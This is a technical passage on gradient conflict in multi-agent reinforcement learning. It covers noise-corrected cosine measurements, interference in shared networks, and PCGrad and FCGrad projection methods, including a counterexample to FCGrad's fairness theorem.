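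Some positive correlation is nearly unavoidable because the group's reward includes the agent's own. If N agents' returns vary randomly, independently and by the same amount, ρ is 1/√N, or 0.5 for four agents. A true cosine of −0.6 with accuracies of 0.3 then gives a measured cosine of about +0.40. The table applies both formulas to that case using the noise scale of 4,032 from the long HalfCheetah episodes, assuming that noise scale holds for both gradients and the estimates have no systematic error.

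| Trajectories per batch | Accuracy of each estimate | Cosine from two separate batches | Cosine from one shared batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | −0.01 | +0.48 |
| 256 | 0.24 | −0.04 | +0.43 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | −0.57 | −0.54 |

Under these assumptions, the shared batch must hold about 3,400 trajectories before it gives the right sign on average. A shared batch can also make gradients that agree appear to conflict. In Coins, for example, one player's lucky pickup is sometimes the other's loss, which makes the two returns vary in opposite directions. Kim and Sycara do not report the noise scale of their games or use separate batches, so it is unclear how often their sign test finds a true conflict.

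### Split batches

The remedy is to divide the play into two halves, A and B, and never to multiply two estimates from the same half. The individual gradient from half A goes with the collective gradient from half B, and the other way round. The average of the two inner products has no shared-batch bias. The halves also give lengths without the inflation due to noise, because the inner product of two independent estimates of the same gradient equals its squared length on average. Putting these together gives a corrected cosine:

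½ (⟨ĝ_ind^A, ĝ_col^B⟩ + ⟨ĝ_ind^B, ĝ_col^A⟩) / √(⟨ĝ_ind^A, ĝ_ind^B⟩ ⟨ĝ_col^A, ĝ_col^B⟩)

Wei and colleagues use independent halves in this way to remove noise from their reference gradients. Comparing the halves also shows how good an estimate is when there is no reference gradient, because the cosine between two independent estimates of the same gradient is about q². In HalfCheetah, the cosine between the estimates from their two halves, each of about a million trajectories, was always at least 0.986, so the combined estimate had a cosine of at least 0.996 with the true gradient for the starting states they used.

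Each episode must go entirely into one half of the data. Steps from the same episode share the same random events, so splitting them between the halves would bring the bias back. The critics should also be trained only on earlier play, or each half's advantages will depend on the other half's returns. Because each estimate uses only half the data, a small sample can make one of the products under the square root negative, which leaves the corrected cosine undefined. The only sound remedy is to collect more play. This is practical in simulation, where a researcher can stop training at a few checkpoints and run the frozen policies for as long as the measurement needs.

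Large gradients often have to be computed in pieces because memory is limited. *CORD* adds up the pieces before testing for conflict, because projecting each piece separately generally produces a different update. Summing first is also right for measuring the cosine, because averaging the cosines of many small pieces keeps all the noise of a small batch, while the cosine of the summed gradients uses all the data.

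### What counts as a small cosine?

Two random directions in a space with d dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the HalfCheetah policy, which has 5,772 parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.013, so a cosine of −0.05 would be a clear signal if the noise were spread evenly over the parameters. The noise in real gradients is far from even, which makes this test too lenient. If both estimates have noise with covariance matrix Σ, d should be replaced by the effective dimension (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. With an effective dimension of 100, chance alone produces values of ±0.1. Shuffling the collective advantages among the sampled steps gives a practical baseline, because it destroys any link between actions and group outcomes without changing the network or the noise.

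Another baseline depends on the size of the group. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that if M gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of 1/√M with their average. If each gradient has length L, its inner product with the average is L²/M and the average has length L/√M, so the cosine is 1/√M.

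Loussouarn and colleagues describe gradient dilution for a single policy whose task passes through M phases, but the geometry carries over to the returns of N agents as functions of one agent's parameters. If those returns had orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine of g_ind and g_col would be 0.71 for two agents, 0.5 for four and 0.22 for twenty, although no agent's interests oppose another's. A cosine that falls as a group grows may therefore show only that the collective objective has more components, each contributing a smaller share of its direction. The cosine between g_ind and e distinguishes dilution from conflict, because it stays at zero under dilution and turns negative when the agent gains at the others' expense.

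The baseline depends on the agent's having as much influence on each of the others' returns as on its own. If g_ind and e are at right angles, the general formula is

cos(g_ind, g_col) = ‖g_ind‖ / √(‖g_ind‖² + ‖e‖²)

An agent that hardly affects anyone else has a cosine near 1 in a group of any size.

Loussouarn and colleagues tested the idea on a policy that moves high-altitude platforms to where mobile-phone demand is greatest. Demand changed from phase to phase, and one network served all phases. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

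| Phases | 1/√M | Cosine of a phase's gradient with the average | Mean cosine between pairs of phases | Pairs with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.675 | −0.053 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.399 | −0.012 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.264 | 0.000 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.195 | 0.002 | 49% |

The cosine with the average follows 1/√M closely, and the combined update harmed at most 2% of phases. Both results are evidence against widespread conflict. They are weaker evidence that the phases' true gradients point in unrelated directions, because each gradient was estimated from only 1,024 steps of play. Estimates that are mostly independent noise are also nearly at right angles to each other and would produce the same figures. Noise also gives 1/√N for agents measured on one shared batch, as in the calculation of ρ above. A cosine near +0.5 in a four-agent game could therefore come from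 unrelated interests, noise, or real conflict hidden by noise.

### The sign depends on how the policy is built

Rescaling a parameter can reverse the sign of the cosine, even without sampling noise. In the cleaning-and-picking example, the gradients were (−4, 2) and (2, 1), and the cosine was −0.6. If one unit of the picking parameter had five times the effect, the gradients would become (−4, 10) and (2, 5). Their inner product would be 42 and the product of their lengths would be 58, so the cosine would be about +0.72, even though the payoffs for cleaning would be the same.

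In general, multiplying the effect of parameter k by s_k changes the inner product to

Σ_k s_k² g_ind,k g_col,k

If the two gradients have the same sign for one parameter and opposite signs for another, the cosine can be positive or negative depending on how the parameters are scaled. Rescaling is certain to preserve the sign only if all the terms in the dot product have the same sign, as in the one-parameter games. The incentives of a game therefore do not determine the sign of the cosine on their own.

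Gradient scales also differ between the layers of one network. The inner product over the whole network is the sum of the layers' inner products, so layers with large gradients dominate it. If cleaning and picking in the example are treated as two layers with one parameter each, cleaning contributes −0.8 to the overall cosine in the original design and picking +0.2, for a total of −0.6. After the change, they contribute −0.14 and +0.86. Their separate cosines are −1 and +1 under both designs, so measuring each layer separately would have revealed the disagreement about cleaning both times. In a real network no layer stands for a single behaviour, so a negative value in one layer only suggests where to look and does not show that the full step harms the group. Recording the layers' inner products is better than recording their cosines, because only the inner products add up to the total.

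The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a parameter change, also alters the scales. Adam, which Kim and Sycara use, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradients, and mixes in the direction of earlier steps. When the gradients are steady, all parameters move by about the same amount. In the cleaning example, with the original scales and a partner who gains 5.5 from each unit of cleaning, the collective gradient is (0.75, 1). Its inner product with the individual gradient (−4, 2) is −1, so a plain gradient step harms the group. Adam's step points along (−1, 1), and its inner product with the collective gradient is +0.25, so it helps the group even though the gradients conflict.

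Wei and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to steps along the gradient itself, excluding adaptive optimisers. *CORD* limits its analysis in the same way and notes that capping the overall length of the gradient, another common precaution, changes only the size of the step. To find out whether an update harmed the group, a researcher can compare the change in the parameters with the collective gradient, estimated from play not used in the update. The cosine between the raw gradients is still useful for describing the objectives as the network represents them.

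The inner product g_indᵀ F⁻¹ g_col does not change when the designer rescales the parameters. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of parameters affects the action probabilities. Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F, so the product measures how a natural-gradient step on the individual objective affects the collective objective. Agents that train with Adam take different steps, so the product does not exactly measure the effect of their updates. Estimating F also takes a lot of computation for a large network.

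### A mean needs a conflict rate beside it

A training run yields thousands of cosines, and their mean can hide large changes during the run. The mean can be zero because the two objectives were unrelated throughout, or because they agreed strongly in the first half and conflicted strongly in the second. The conflict rate, which is the share of updates with a negative cosine, helps distinguish a steady weak relation from one that changes sign.

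Two records from 2026 show how the figures behave, though neither concerns conflict between agents. With twenty phases, Loussouarn and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.002 between pairs of phases and a negative value for 49% of pairs. Almost no phase suffered, because the effect on a phase depends on the sum of its inner products with all the others, and the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 49% rate that half the phases were damaging each other. In a game, the same mistake would be to count how often g_ind conflicts with some other agent's gradient and report that as conflict with the group. The 60% rate for two phases is also only three pairs out of five, because each of the five runs had a single pair.

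The other record is the conflict rate of 48.2% in *CORD*, between the reinforcement-learning and distillation gradients of one language model. If the 2,741 updates were independent and each conflict were decided by a coin toss, the rate would fall between 48.1% and 51.9% in 95 of 100 such logs, so the rate alone is no evidence of a systematic relation between the two gradients. *CORD* also computes both gradients on the same minibatch, so they may share errors. Its argument that the negative updates matter is based on a separate calculation from the same log, in which adding a conflicting distillation gradient reduced the predicted progress on the reward objective.

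Noise distorts the recorded conflict rate, meaning the share of updates with a negative cosine, as well as the mean cosine. Suppose two separate batches turn a true cosine of −0.6 into an average reading of −0.05. If the readings follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 71% of them are negative, although the conflict is present at every update. With one shared batch and the reading of +0.40 calculated earlier, the same spread would put the recorded conflict rate at practically zero.

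## How does a conflict of interest differ from interference between agents that share a network?

Researchers also use "gradient conflict" to describe cross-agent interference, which is a different problem. Many multi-agent systems use parameter sharing, in which several agents use and train one network, so each agent's experience improves the policy of all. If two agents' updates push the network in opposing directions, they partly cancel out. This can happen even when the agents have exactly the same reward. A negative cosine similarity is therefore evidence of a conflict of interest only if it compares the gradient of an individual objective with that of the collective objective.

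### Four gradients and two comparisons

Two agents have two returns, V₁ and V₂, and two sets of policy parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. This makes four gradients:

| | Over agent 1's parameters | Over agent 2's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's return | ∇_θ₁ V₁ | ∇_θ₂ V₁ |
| Agent 2's return | ∇_θ₁ V₂ | ∇_θ₂ V₂ |

A conflict of interest is between two gradients with respect to the same agent's policy parameters. For agent 1, these are its individual gradient, ∇_θ₁ V₁, and its effect-on-others gradient, e = ∇_θ₁ V₂. Measures of interference instead compare ∇_θ₁ V₁ with ∇_θ₂ V₂, the gradients that the agents follow to improve their own returns. This comparison makes sense only if θ₁ and θ₂ are the same parameters, because otherwise the two updates change different numbers.

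When agents have separate networks, there is no interference cosine to compute. The networks may differ in size, and even if their designs are identical, the tenth parameter of one has no particular relation to the tenth of the other. Reordering the hidden units of one network, together with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged but changes the inner product of the two gradients. If each gradient is extended to cover both agents' parameters, it is zero on the other agent's parameters, so the inner product is always zero.

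For separate networks, the useful calculation compares the gradients of both agents' returns with respect to agent 1's parameters, and then with respect to agent 2's. The two results can differ because agent 1 may be learning something that hurts agent 2 while agent 2 is learning something that helps agent 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the two comparisons have opposite signs. Suppose both players share one parameter, the probability of cooperating. Both individual gradients are −2, so the cosine between them is +1. Each player's collective gradient is +1, so its cosine with the individual gradient is −1. The two individual gradients therefore push the shared parameter in the same direction, which makes both players worse off.

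Sharing the parameter doesn't solve the dilemma because standard training credits each player only with the effects of its own actions. A player's payoff also rises by 4 per unit increase in its partner's probability of cooperating. If the update counted both effects of the shared parameter, the slope would be −2 + 4 = +2, and both players would learn to cooperate.

### Interference when agents want the same thing

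*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the reverse case, in which agents have the same interests but their gradients conflict. It uses two simple games to study how sharing a network affects learning. In the Specialisation Game, which has n agents and n actions, agents should choose different actions. If k agents choose the same action, each of them gets 1/k, so two agents each get 1 if their actions differ and 0.5 if they match. In the Synchronisation Game, agents should all choose the same action. If k agents choose the same action, each of them gets 1/(n − k + 1), which reaches 1 only when all n agents agree.

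In the two-agent games, both agents always receive the same reward. With more agents, the payoffs can differ, but the agents' interests remain close. In the Specialisation Game, the total payoff is the number of distinct actions chosen, and if the others' actions are fixed, no agent can gain from a switch that lowers this total. When the others choose at random, the individual and collective gradients can still differ, so only the two-agent game rules out a conflict of interest entirely.

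Tessera and colleagues trained three kinds of policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In the first, each agent had its own network. In the second, all agents shared one. In the third, they shared a network that also received an agent ID, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which agent was acting. Each episode lasted ten steps, and agents saw everyone's actions from the previous step. The table gives average rewards over ten random seeds.

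| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
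| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Neither separate nor shared networks were best in both games. In Specialisation, the shared network's scores match 1/n, the payoff when all agents choose the same action. Without IDs, agents that see the same thing have the same action probabilities. Tessera and colleagues prove that such a policy cannot average more than 0.75 in the two-agent one-shot game. Adding IDs removes this limit, but 16 agents with IDs still scored only 0.13, which corresponds to about two distinct actions.

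At 16 agents, the separate networks' score of 0.64 is no better than chance, though it is much higher than the shared network's. If n agents each pick one of n actions at random, the expected share of actions that at least one agent picks is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is also their average payoff. For 16 agents, this is 0.64. The separate networks' lead therefore shows only that they avoided crowding onto one or two actions, not that they learned to divide the actions among themselves. With two agents, they did learn something, since they reached 0.88 and chance gives 0.75.

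### Why IDs were not enough

An agent ID gives a shared network the information it needs to treat agents differently, but training may still fail to use it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) identified this problem in a game where agents must reach landmarks of their own colour but cannot see which colour they are. A shared network without IDs lacks the information to solve the game. The paper found that agents with IDs still interfered with each other's learning, because one set of parameters had to represent several different policies.

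Tessera and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the cosine between agents' gradients over the shared parameters. In the Specialisation Game, the cosines were negative when the network received both IDs and observations. When it received only IDs, the cosines were close to zero and scores improved at every group size. Scores improved even with two and four agents, whose observations are short, so input length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

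A small model shows how observations can create the conflict. Suppose two agents in the Specialisation Game choose between actions A and B. Each agent's tendency to choose A is the sum of two weights, one attached to an observation that both agents share and one attached to that agent's own ID. Agent 1 currently chooses A with probability 0.7 and agent 2 with probability 0.3. The slope of the common payoff is 0.5 minus the partner's probability of choosing A, which is +0.2 for agent 1 and −0.2 for agent 2. Apart from a positive factor that is the same for both, their gradients over the observation weight, agent 1's ID weight and agent 2's ID weight are

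g₁ = (0.2, 0.2, 0)  and  g₂ = (−0.2, 0, −0.2)

The cosine between the two agents' gradients is −0.5, although both agents benefit equally from choosing different actions. Their updates to the observation weight cancel out. Removing the observation removes that weight and leaves the gradients (0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2), which are at right angles.

The ID weights in this model still make the agents' policies diverge, so a negative cosine doesn't by itself prevent specialisation. In a larger network, hidden units combine IDs with observations, and fewer parameters are specific to one agent's updates. Results from the one-shot versions of the games are consistent with this explanation. Agents in these versions have no previous actions to observe, and in the Specialisation Game a shared network with IDs stayed close to the best possible score as the group grew.

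### How a hypernetwork separates the two influences

Agents cannot discard their observations in most tasks. Tessera and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another network. It receives a description of agent i, called an embedding, and outputs that agent's policy parameters θ_i. The resulting policy chooses actions based on observations. The agents share the hypernetwork's parameters, ψ, but each has its own policy.

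For a common return, the chain rule gives the gradient over ψ as

∇_ψ J = Σ_i J_i Z_i

Here Z_i is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i's own network, averaged over the observations and actions in the sampled play. J_i measures how changing the hypernetwork changes agent i's parameters. It depends on the agent's embedding and ψ, but not on the sampled play. Training therefore averages each agent's noisy experience separately before combining the agents' updates. In a shared network with agent IDs, by contrast, every sampled step changes the same weights directly, with the observation and the ID mixed together.

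How much conflict this removes depends on the hypernetwork. If it is linear, uses a separate ID for each agent and has no shared bias term, the agents' updates cannot interfere, because each agent has its own parameters, as if it had been given a separate network. A hypernetwork with hidden layers still shares parameters between agents, so their updates can conflict. In the Specialisation Game, this version had less gradient conflict than the shared network with IDs and scored higher.

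The larger experiments covered 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. In Dispersion, four agents must each collect a different piece of food. The hypernetworks performed as well as separate networks, while ordinary shared networks performed poorly, even with as many parameters as the hypernetworks. When the researchers also fed observations into the hypernetwork, mixing the two influences again, performance fell in Dispersion and in a task where 17 agents control parts of one simulated body. In StarCraft battles that favour similar behaviour, the hypernetwork had about the same final win rates as ordinary shared networks.

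In a navigation game with four agents, the average cosine distance between the learned embeddings, which is 1 for vectors at right angles, fell to 0.88 when all agents had the same goal but stayed at 1.01 when their goals differed. This supports the idea that the hypernetwork learns how much the agents should have in common. However, the hypernetwork also reduced the variance of the policy gradients, so the experiments do not establish how much of its advantage came from less conflict and how much from less noise.

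### Interference inside a network and inside an agent

Updates can cancel in one part of a network while the rest continues to learn. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GradPS*, call neurons "futile" when updates from different agents cancel in them. The observation weight in the model above is a small-scale example of this problem. During training, GradPS makes several copies of each futile neuron and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose gradients conflict little. Agents in a group still learn from each other's experience, while different groups can change their copies in different directions. Qin and colleagues found that this produced more diverse behaviour and good performance.

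Agents may also disagree about only one aspect of an update. *HPS* splits the gradient for a neuron's weight vector into one part that changes the vector's length and another that changes its direction. Agents sharing a network largely agreed on the direction but disagreed substantially on the length. The method therefore shares the direction and gives each agent its own scale. In such a network, a negative cosine over all parameters would overstate how different the agents' desired behaviours are.

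Interference can occur even within a single agent, where there is no second agent whose interests could explain the conflict. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the gradients of one policy in different phases of a task, such as exploring and handling objects. Its conflict score averages the size of the negative cosines over all pairs of phases, counting positive cosines as zero. With one set of parameters for all phases, the score ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 and settled at around 0.45. With separate parameters for different phases, it was near zero by epoch 50.

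Hou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Protected Value Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study another conflict within an agent, between joint actions. In value decomposition, each agent learns a utility for each of its actions, and a mixing network combines these utilities into an estimate of the team's return. The methods they examine ensure that raising an agent's utility never lowers the combined estimate during training. Whether a sample raises or lowers an agent's utility therefore depends only on whether the team did better or worse than estimated.

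Suppose that action a₁ earns the team 10 if the partner chooses b₁, but −10 if it chooses b₂ or b₃. If the agent's estimate of the utility of a₁ starts at zero, the first outcome raises it and the other two lower it. If the partner tries all three actions equally often, the agent learns to avoid a₁, even though a₁ is part of the best joint action. Hou and colleagues define interference by the opposite signs of these changes, without using a cosine. The conflicting samples all involve the same agent and the same team reward.

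Their method groups similar states and searches each group for joint actions that did better than the current estimates. It then gives less weight to samples that share an action with the best of these joint actions but push that action's utility in the opposite direction. It also rewards visits to rarely seen states. The researchers tested it with five seeds on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which agents control a team of units. With five marines against six, it won 67% of battles, compared with 58% for QMIX, the value-decomposition method it builds on. With eight against nine, it won 92%, compared with 76% for QMIX.

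Only part of these gains came from reducing interference. Without the reweighting, the win rates were 63% and 83%, still above QMIX. On the MMM2 map, removing the reweighting lowered the win rate only from 74% to 72%, while removing the reward for rarely seen states lowered it to 48%. These results therefore support the combined method more than they support the claim that gradient interference is the main obstacle.

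### A consensus across different parameters

*GRASP* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify, because it finds a consensus among gradients taken over different parameters. The agents share a team reward, and each computes the gradient g_i of the team's return over its own parameters. The method then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, with no negative weights. This consensus direction, u*, has a non-negative inner product with every agent's gradient. Each agent then moves along g_i + u*.

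Adding the gradients entry by entry is meaningful if the agents share parameters. But GRASP defines each g_i over that agent's own parameters, so with separate networks u* depends on the arbitrary order of the networks' hidden units. The agents also have the same return, so they have no conflict of interest to resolve. Peshkin and colleagues' result implies that the agents' ordinary simultaneous steps already add up to a step along the team's gradient, and no other small step of the same length increases the return more.

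Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent's gradient fails to account for the others changing at the same time. This can be a problem for longer steps. Suppose both agents in the two-player Specialisation Game choose A with probability 0.9. Each gains by choosing B more often, so the slope of the expected payoff with respect to each agent's probability of choosing A is −0.4, and the two gradients would have a cosine of +1 over a shared parameter. But if both probabilities fall to 0.1, the expected payoff is 0.59, the same as before. The agents gain nothing because they both moved too far at once, even though they have the same interests and their gradients agree.

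The experiments used three seeds to compare GRASP with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees information about the whole team. GRASP raised the win rate from 82% to 91% in the battle of five marines against six, from 72% to 97% on MMM2, and from 94.7% to 97.0% in a battle of 27 marines against 30. On another map the win rate rose from 62% to 78%, but the standard deviations were about 35 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues write that GRASP consistently outperforms MAPPO, yet in one of the three randomised StarCraft scenarios GRASP won 47% of battles and MAPPO won 57%. These results measure overall performance, so they do not show whether GRASP reduced negative cosines or whether those cosines caused MAPPO's losses.

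### A test that separates the two

To distinguish interference from conflict of interest, researchers can change the networks and the rewards one at a time. Separate networks remove interference between agents but leave their incentives unchanged. If the agents instead keep the same architecture and receive a common reward, each agent's individual gradient equals its collective gradient, but shared parameters can still receive opposing updates.

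| | Individual rewards | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Both are possible | Only interference is possible |
| Separate networks | Only conflict of interest is possible | Neither is possible |

The test works best at a single checkpoint, without retraining. A researcher can copy the shared network once for each agent, which leaves every agent's behaviour unchanged, and then estimate all four gradients from the same policies. To test for a conflict of interest, the researcher compares an agent's individual and collective gradients over its own copy. To test for interference, the researcher replaces the individual rewards with the group's average reward, recomputes the advantages, and compares different agents' gradients over the original shared parameters. If the cosine is still negative, different rewards cannot be the cause. The precautions against sampling noise apply to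 both measurements.

Training new agents under each condition tests whether the conflict affects the outcome. If performance recovers with separate networks, sharing was part of the problem, and if it recovers with a common reward, incentives probably were. In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup runs, agents did far better with a common reward, which suggests that incentives were part of the problem there. However, retrained agents reach different policies, so a change in their cosines may reflect the new policies instead of the change in rewards or networks.

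Separating the networks also changes more than the direction of the updates. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language models in which every role received the same reward for a correct final answer. In one setup, three voters solved a mathematics problem and an aggregator chose or combined their answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the team reached 50.9% accuracy when the voters and aggregator had separate trainable parameters and 46.5% when they shared them.

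The gap arose at least partly because the training method averaged each answer's loss over its own length, which gave the aggregator's short outputs a large share of the combined gradient and slowed the voters' learning. After Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles by output length, the shared model learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak accuracy, then declined, as the separate models had. They trained each configuration only once, but the result shows that unequal weights can cause a gap between shared and separate networks. A claim that the roles' gradients conflict in direction therefore also requires measuring their cosine similarity.

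Agents can also fail when neither kind of conflict is possible. In the Synchronisation Game, two agents with the same reward averaged 0.83 with separate networks but reached 1.00 with a shared one. With separate networks, the agents had to find a common choice on their own, whereas sharing a network made them behave alike from the start.

The right remedy depends on which problem is present. Projection methods such as PCGrad can be applied to the gradients in either case, but a better way of sharing parameters addresses only interference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, agents with separate networks or a hypernetwork would still learn to defect.

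## What happens when the conflicting part of an update is removed?

A researcher can also leave the networks and rewards unchanged and alter the update instead. Before each step, the agent compares its individual and collective gradients. If they conflict, it uses projection to remove from one gradient the part that points against the other. Yu and colleagues call their version for multi-task learning PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Kim and Sycara adapted it to mixed-motive games as FCGrad, which is also designed to even out the agents' returns.

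### Projection in numbers

In the cleaning-and-picking example, the individual gradient was (−4, 2), the collective gradient was (2, 1), and their inner product was −6. Adding them as a compromise gives (−2, 3), which has an inner product of −1 with the collective gradient, so a small step along the sum still lowers the group's return. The individual gradient dominates the sum because it is twice as long as the collective one.

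Projection subtracts from each gradient its component along the other:

g̃_ind = g_ind − (⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ / ‖g_col‖²) g_col = (−4, 2) + 1.2 (2, 1) = (−1.6, 3.2)

g̃_col = g_col − (⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ / ‖g_ind‖²) g_ind = (2, 1) + 0.3 (−4, 2) = (0.8, 1.6)

After projection, the individual gradient is perpendicular to g_col, and the collective gradient is perpendicular to g_ind. The table shows how each possible update changes the returns per unit of step size.

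| Update | Direction | Agent's return | Partner's return | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual gradient | (−4, 2) | +20 | −32 | −6 |
| Plain sum | (−2, 3) | +14 | −16 | −1 |
| Projected individual gradient | (−1.6, 3.2) | +12.8 | −12.8 | 0 |
| Average of the two projected gradients | (−0.4, 2.4) | +6.4 | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| Projected collective gradient | (0.8, 1.6) | 0 | +6.4 | +3.2 |
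| Collective gradient | (2, 1) | −6 | +16 | +5 |

The average of the two projected gradients improves both objectives, which the plain sum did not. The partner still loses, because projection prevents harm to the group's average but not to individual members. A step along the projected individual gradient leaves the group's average unchanged, so the others together lose exactly what the agent gains.

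### PCGrad and the points where it stops

PCGrad handles any number of tasks. For each task, it goes through the other tasks in random order and projects the task's gradient only when its cosine with the other task's gradient is negative. It then passes the sum of the resulting gradients to the optimiser. With the two gradients above, the update is (−0.8, 4.8), twice the average in the table.

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad, applied to two tasks, converges either to the lowest possible total loss or to a point where the cosine similarity between the two gradients is −1. In the second case, the gradients have opposite directions, so projection reduces both to zero and learning stops, even though the total loss may be far from its minimum. The theorem assumes that both losses are convex and differentiable, that their sum is L-smooth, and that the step size is at most 1/L.

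*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) shows that PCGrad stops at points where the cosine between gradients is exactly −1, even if the losses are not convex. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because training uses noisy gradient estimates, whose cosine will rarely be exactly −1. They say learning could slow down if the cosine stayed close to −1, but they did not see this in their experiments.

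A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step achieves a lower total loss than one step along the plain sum of the gradients. The curvature must be high, and the gradients must conflict strongly enough given how much they differ in length. In the example, the cosine is −0.6, but it would have to be −0.8 or lower. The step size must also be at least 2/L, whereas the convergence theorem requires at most 1/L, so the two theorems never cover the same step size.

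### How FCGrad chooses which gradient to project

FCGrad uses only one of the two projected gradients at a time. At each update, an agent does the following:

1. It computes g_ind, g_col and their inner product.
2. If the inner product is zero or positive, it moves along the weighted sum (1 − β) g_ind + β g_col, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher sets for each game.
3. If the inner product is negative and the agent's own expected return is no higher than the group's average, it moves along the projected individual gradient.
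4. If the inner product is negative and the agent's own expected return is higher than the group's average, it moves along the projected collective gradient.

When the objectives conflict, the update therefore follows the gradient of the one with the lower value, after projection removes the part that would reduce the other. In the example, this reduces inequality whichever objective is lower. An agent that earns less than average would move along (−1.6, 3.2), taking 12.8 from its partner per unit of step size. An agent that earns more than average would move along (0.8, 1.6), which would give its partner 6.4 per unit and leave its own earnings unchanged.

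*CORD* traces one-sided projection of this kind to A-GEM, a method for learning tasks in sequence that protects performance on stored examples from earlier tasks. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also ranks objectives, extending PCGrad with priorities that distinguish a robot's task objectives from regularisers, the terms that keep its behaviour within bounds. FCGrad's ranking can change at every update because it depends on who is currently worse off.

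The rule has consequences that Kim and Sycara do not discuss. When all agents earn the same, every agent in conflict follows its projected individual gradient, and to first order none of these steps raises the group's return. Agents with equally low returns therefore have to learn cooperation from the updates without conflict, where β sets the weight of the collective objective. This may be one reason the choice of β matters so much. In Harvest, FCGrad's geometric mean return was highest with β between 0.7 and 0.8.

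FCGrad's update also jumps when the cosine crosses zero. The agent follows the weighted sum of the two gradients when the cosine is just above zero, but only one of them when it is just below, and that gradient is almost unchanged because there is hardly any conflict to remove. PCGrad's update changes smoothly at this point. With noisy estimates of a cosine near zero, an FCGrad agent would switch back and forth between two quite different updates.

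### The two theorems

In their first theorem, Kim and Sycara prove that a single, sufficiently small FCGrad step lowers neither the agent's own expected return nor the group's, provided both are differentiable and L-smooth. When the two gradients don't conflict, the step follows their weighted sum, which has a positive inner product with both. When they do conflict, it follows the projected gradient, which has a positive inner product with its own objective's gradient and an inner product of zero with the other.

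The second theorem concerns fairness in the long run. It states that the gap between an agent's expected return and the group's average shrinks to zero, so that all agents end up with the same return if they all use FCGrad. Besides smoothness, it makes two assumptions:

- The step sizes add up to infinity, their squares add up to a finite number, and no step is larger than the current gap divided by L.
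- Conflicts keep recurring. As long as the gap exceeds any given size, another conflict will come at some later update.

The proof tracks half the squared gap between an agent's return and the group's average. In a conflict, if the agent's return is below average, it rises while the average stays the same. If the agent's return is above average, it stays the same while the average rises. The gap shrinks in both cases. Updates without conflict can widen it, but the limits on the step sizes keep their total effect finite. The proof assumes that conflicts recur, which guarantees enough steps that shrink the gap. Kim and Sycara defend this assumption by arguing that tension between self-interest and cooperation persists near an equilibrium. In their conclusion, they concede that the assumption may not hold in practice, partly because β influences where the policy goes between conflicts.

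### Testing the guarantees

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all the assumptions of the second theorem, and the gap between each player's expected payoff and the average never closes. With the payoffs used earlier, a player that cooperates with probability p against a partner that cooperates with probability q expects 1 − 2p + 4q. If the first player cooperates with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, their expected payoffs are −0.4 and 4.4, and the average is 2. Each player's individual and collective gradients are still −2 and +1, with a cosine of −1, so projection reduces every update to zero. The players' probabilities of cooperating never change, and each player's expected payoff stays 2.4 away from the average.

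The error is in a step of the proof that assumes the projected gradient is at least half as long as the shorter of the two original gradients. Projection multiplies a gradient's length by √(1 − cos²), which is 0.8 at a cosine of −0.6 but only 0.14 at −0.99 and zero at −1. This assumption can fail once the cosine is below about −0.87.

A larger network would not help in this game. Without observations, any network outputs a single probability of cooperating, so both gradients are multiples of that probability's gradient and lie on the same line. Yu and colleagues' argument about noise does not apply either, because noise can flip the sign of a gradient estimate but cannot move it off that line. The players' policies would change only when errors made the two signs agree. In Cleanup or Harvest, a policy makes many different choices, so a cosine of exactly −1 is much less likely.

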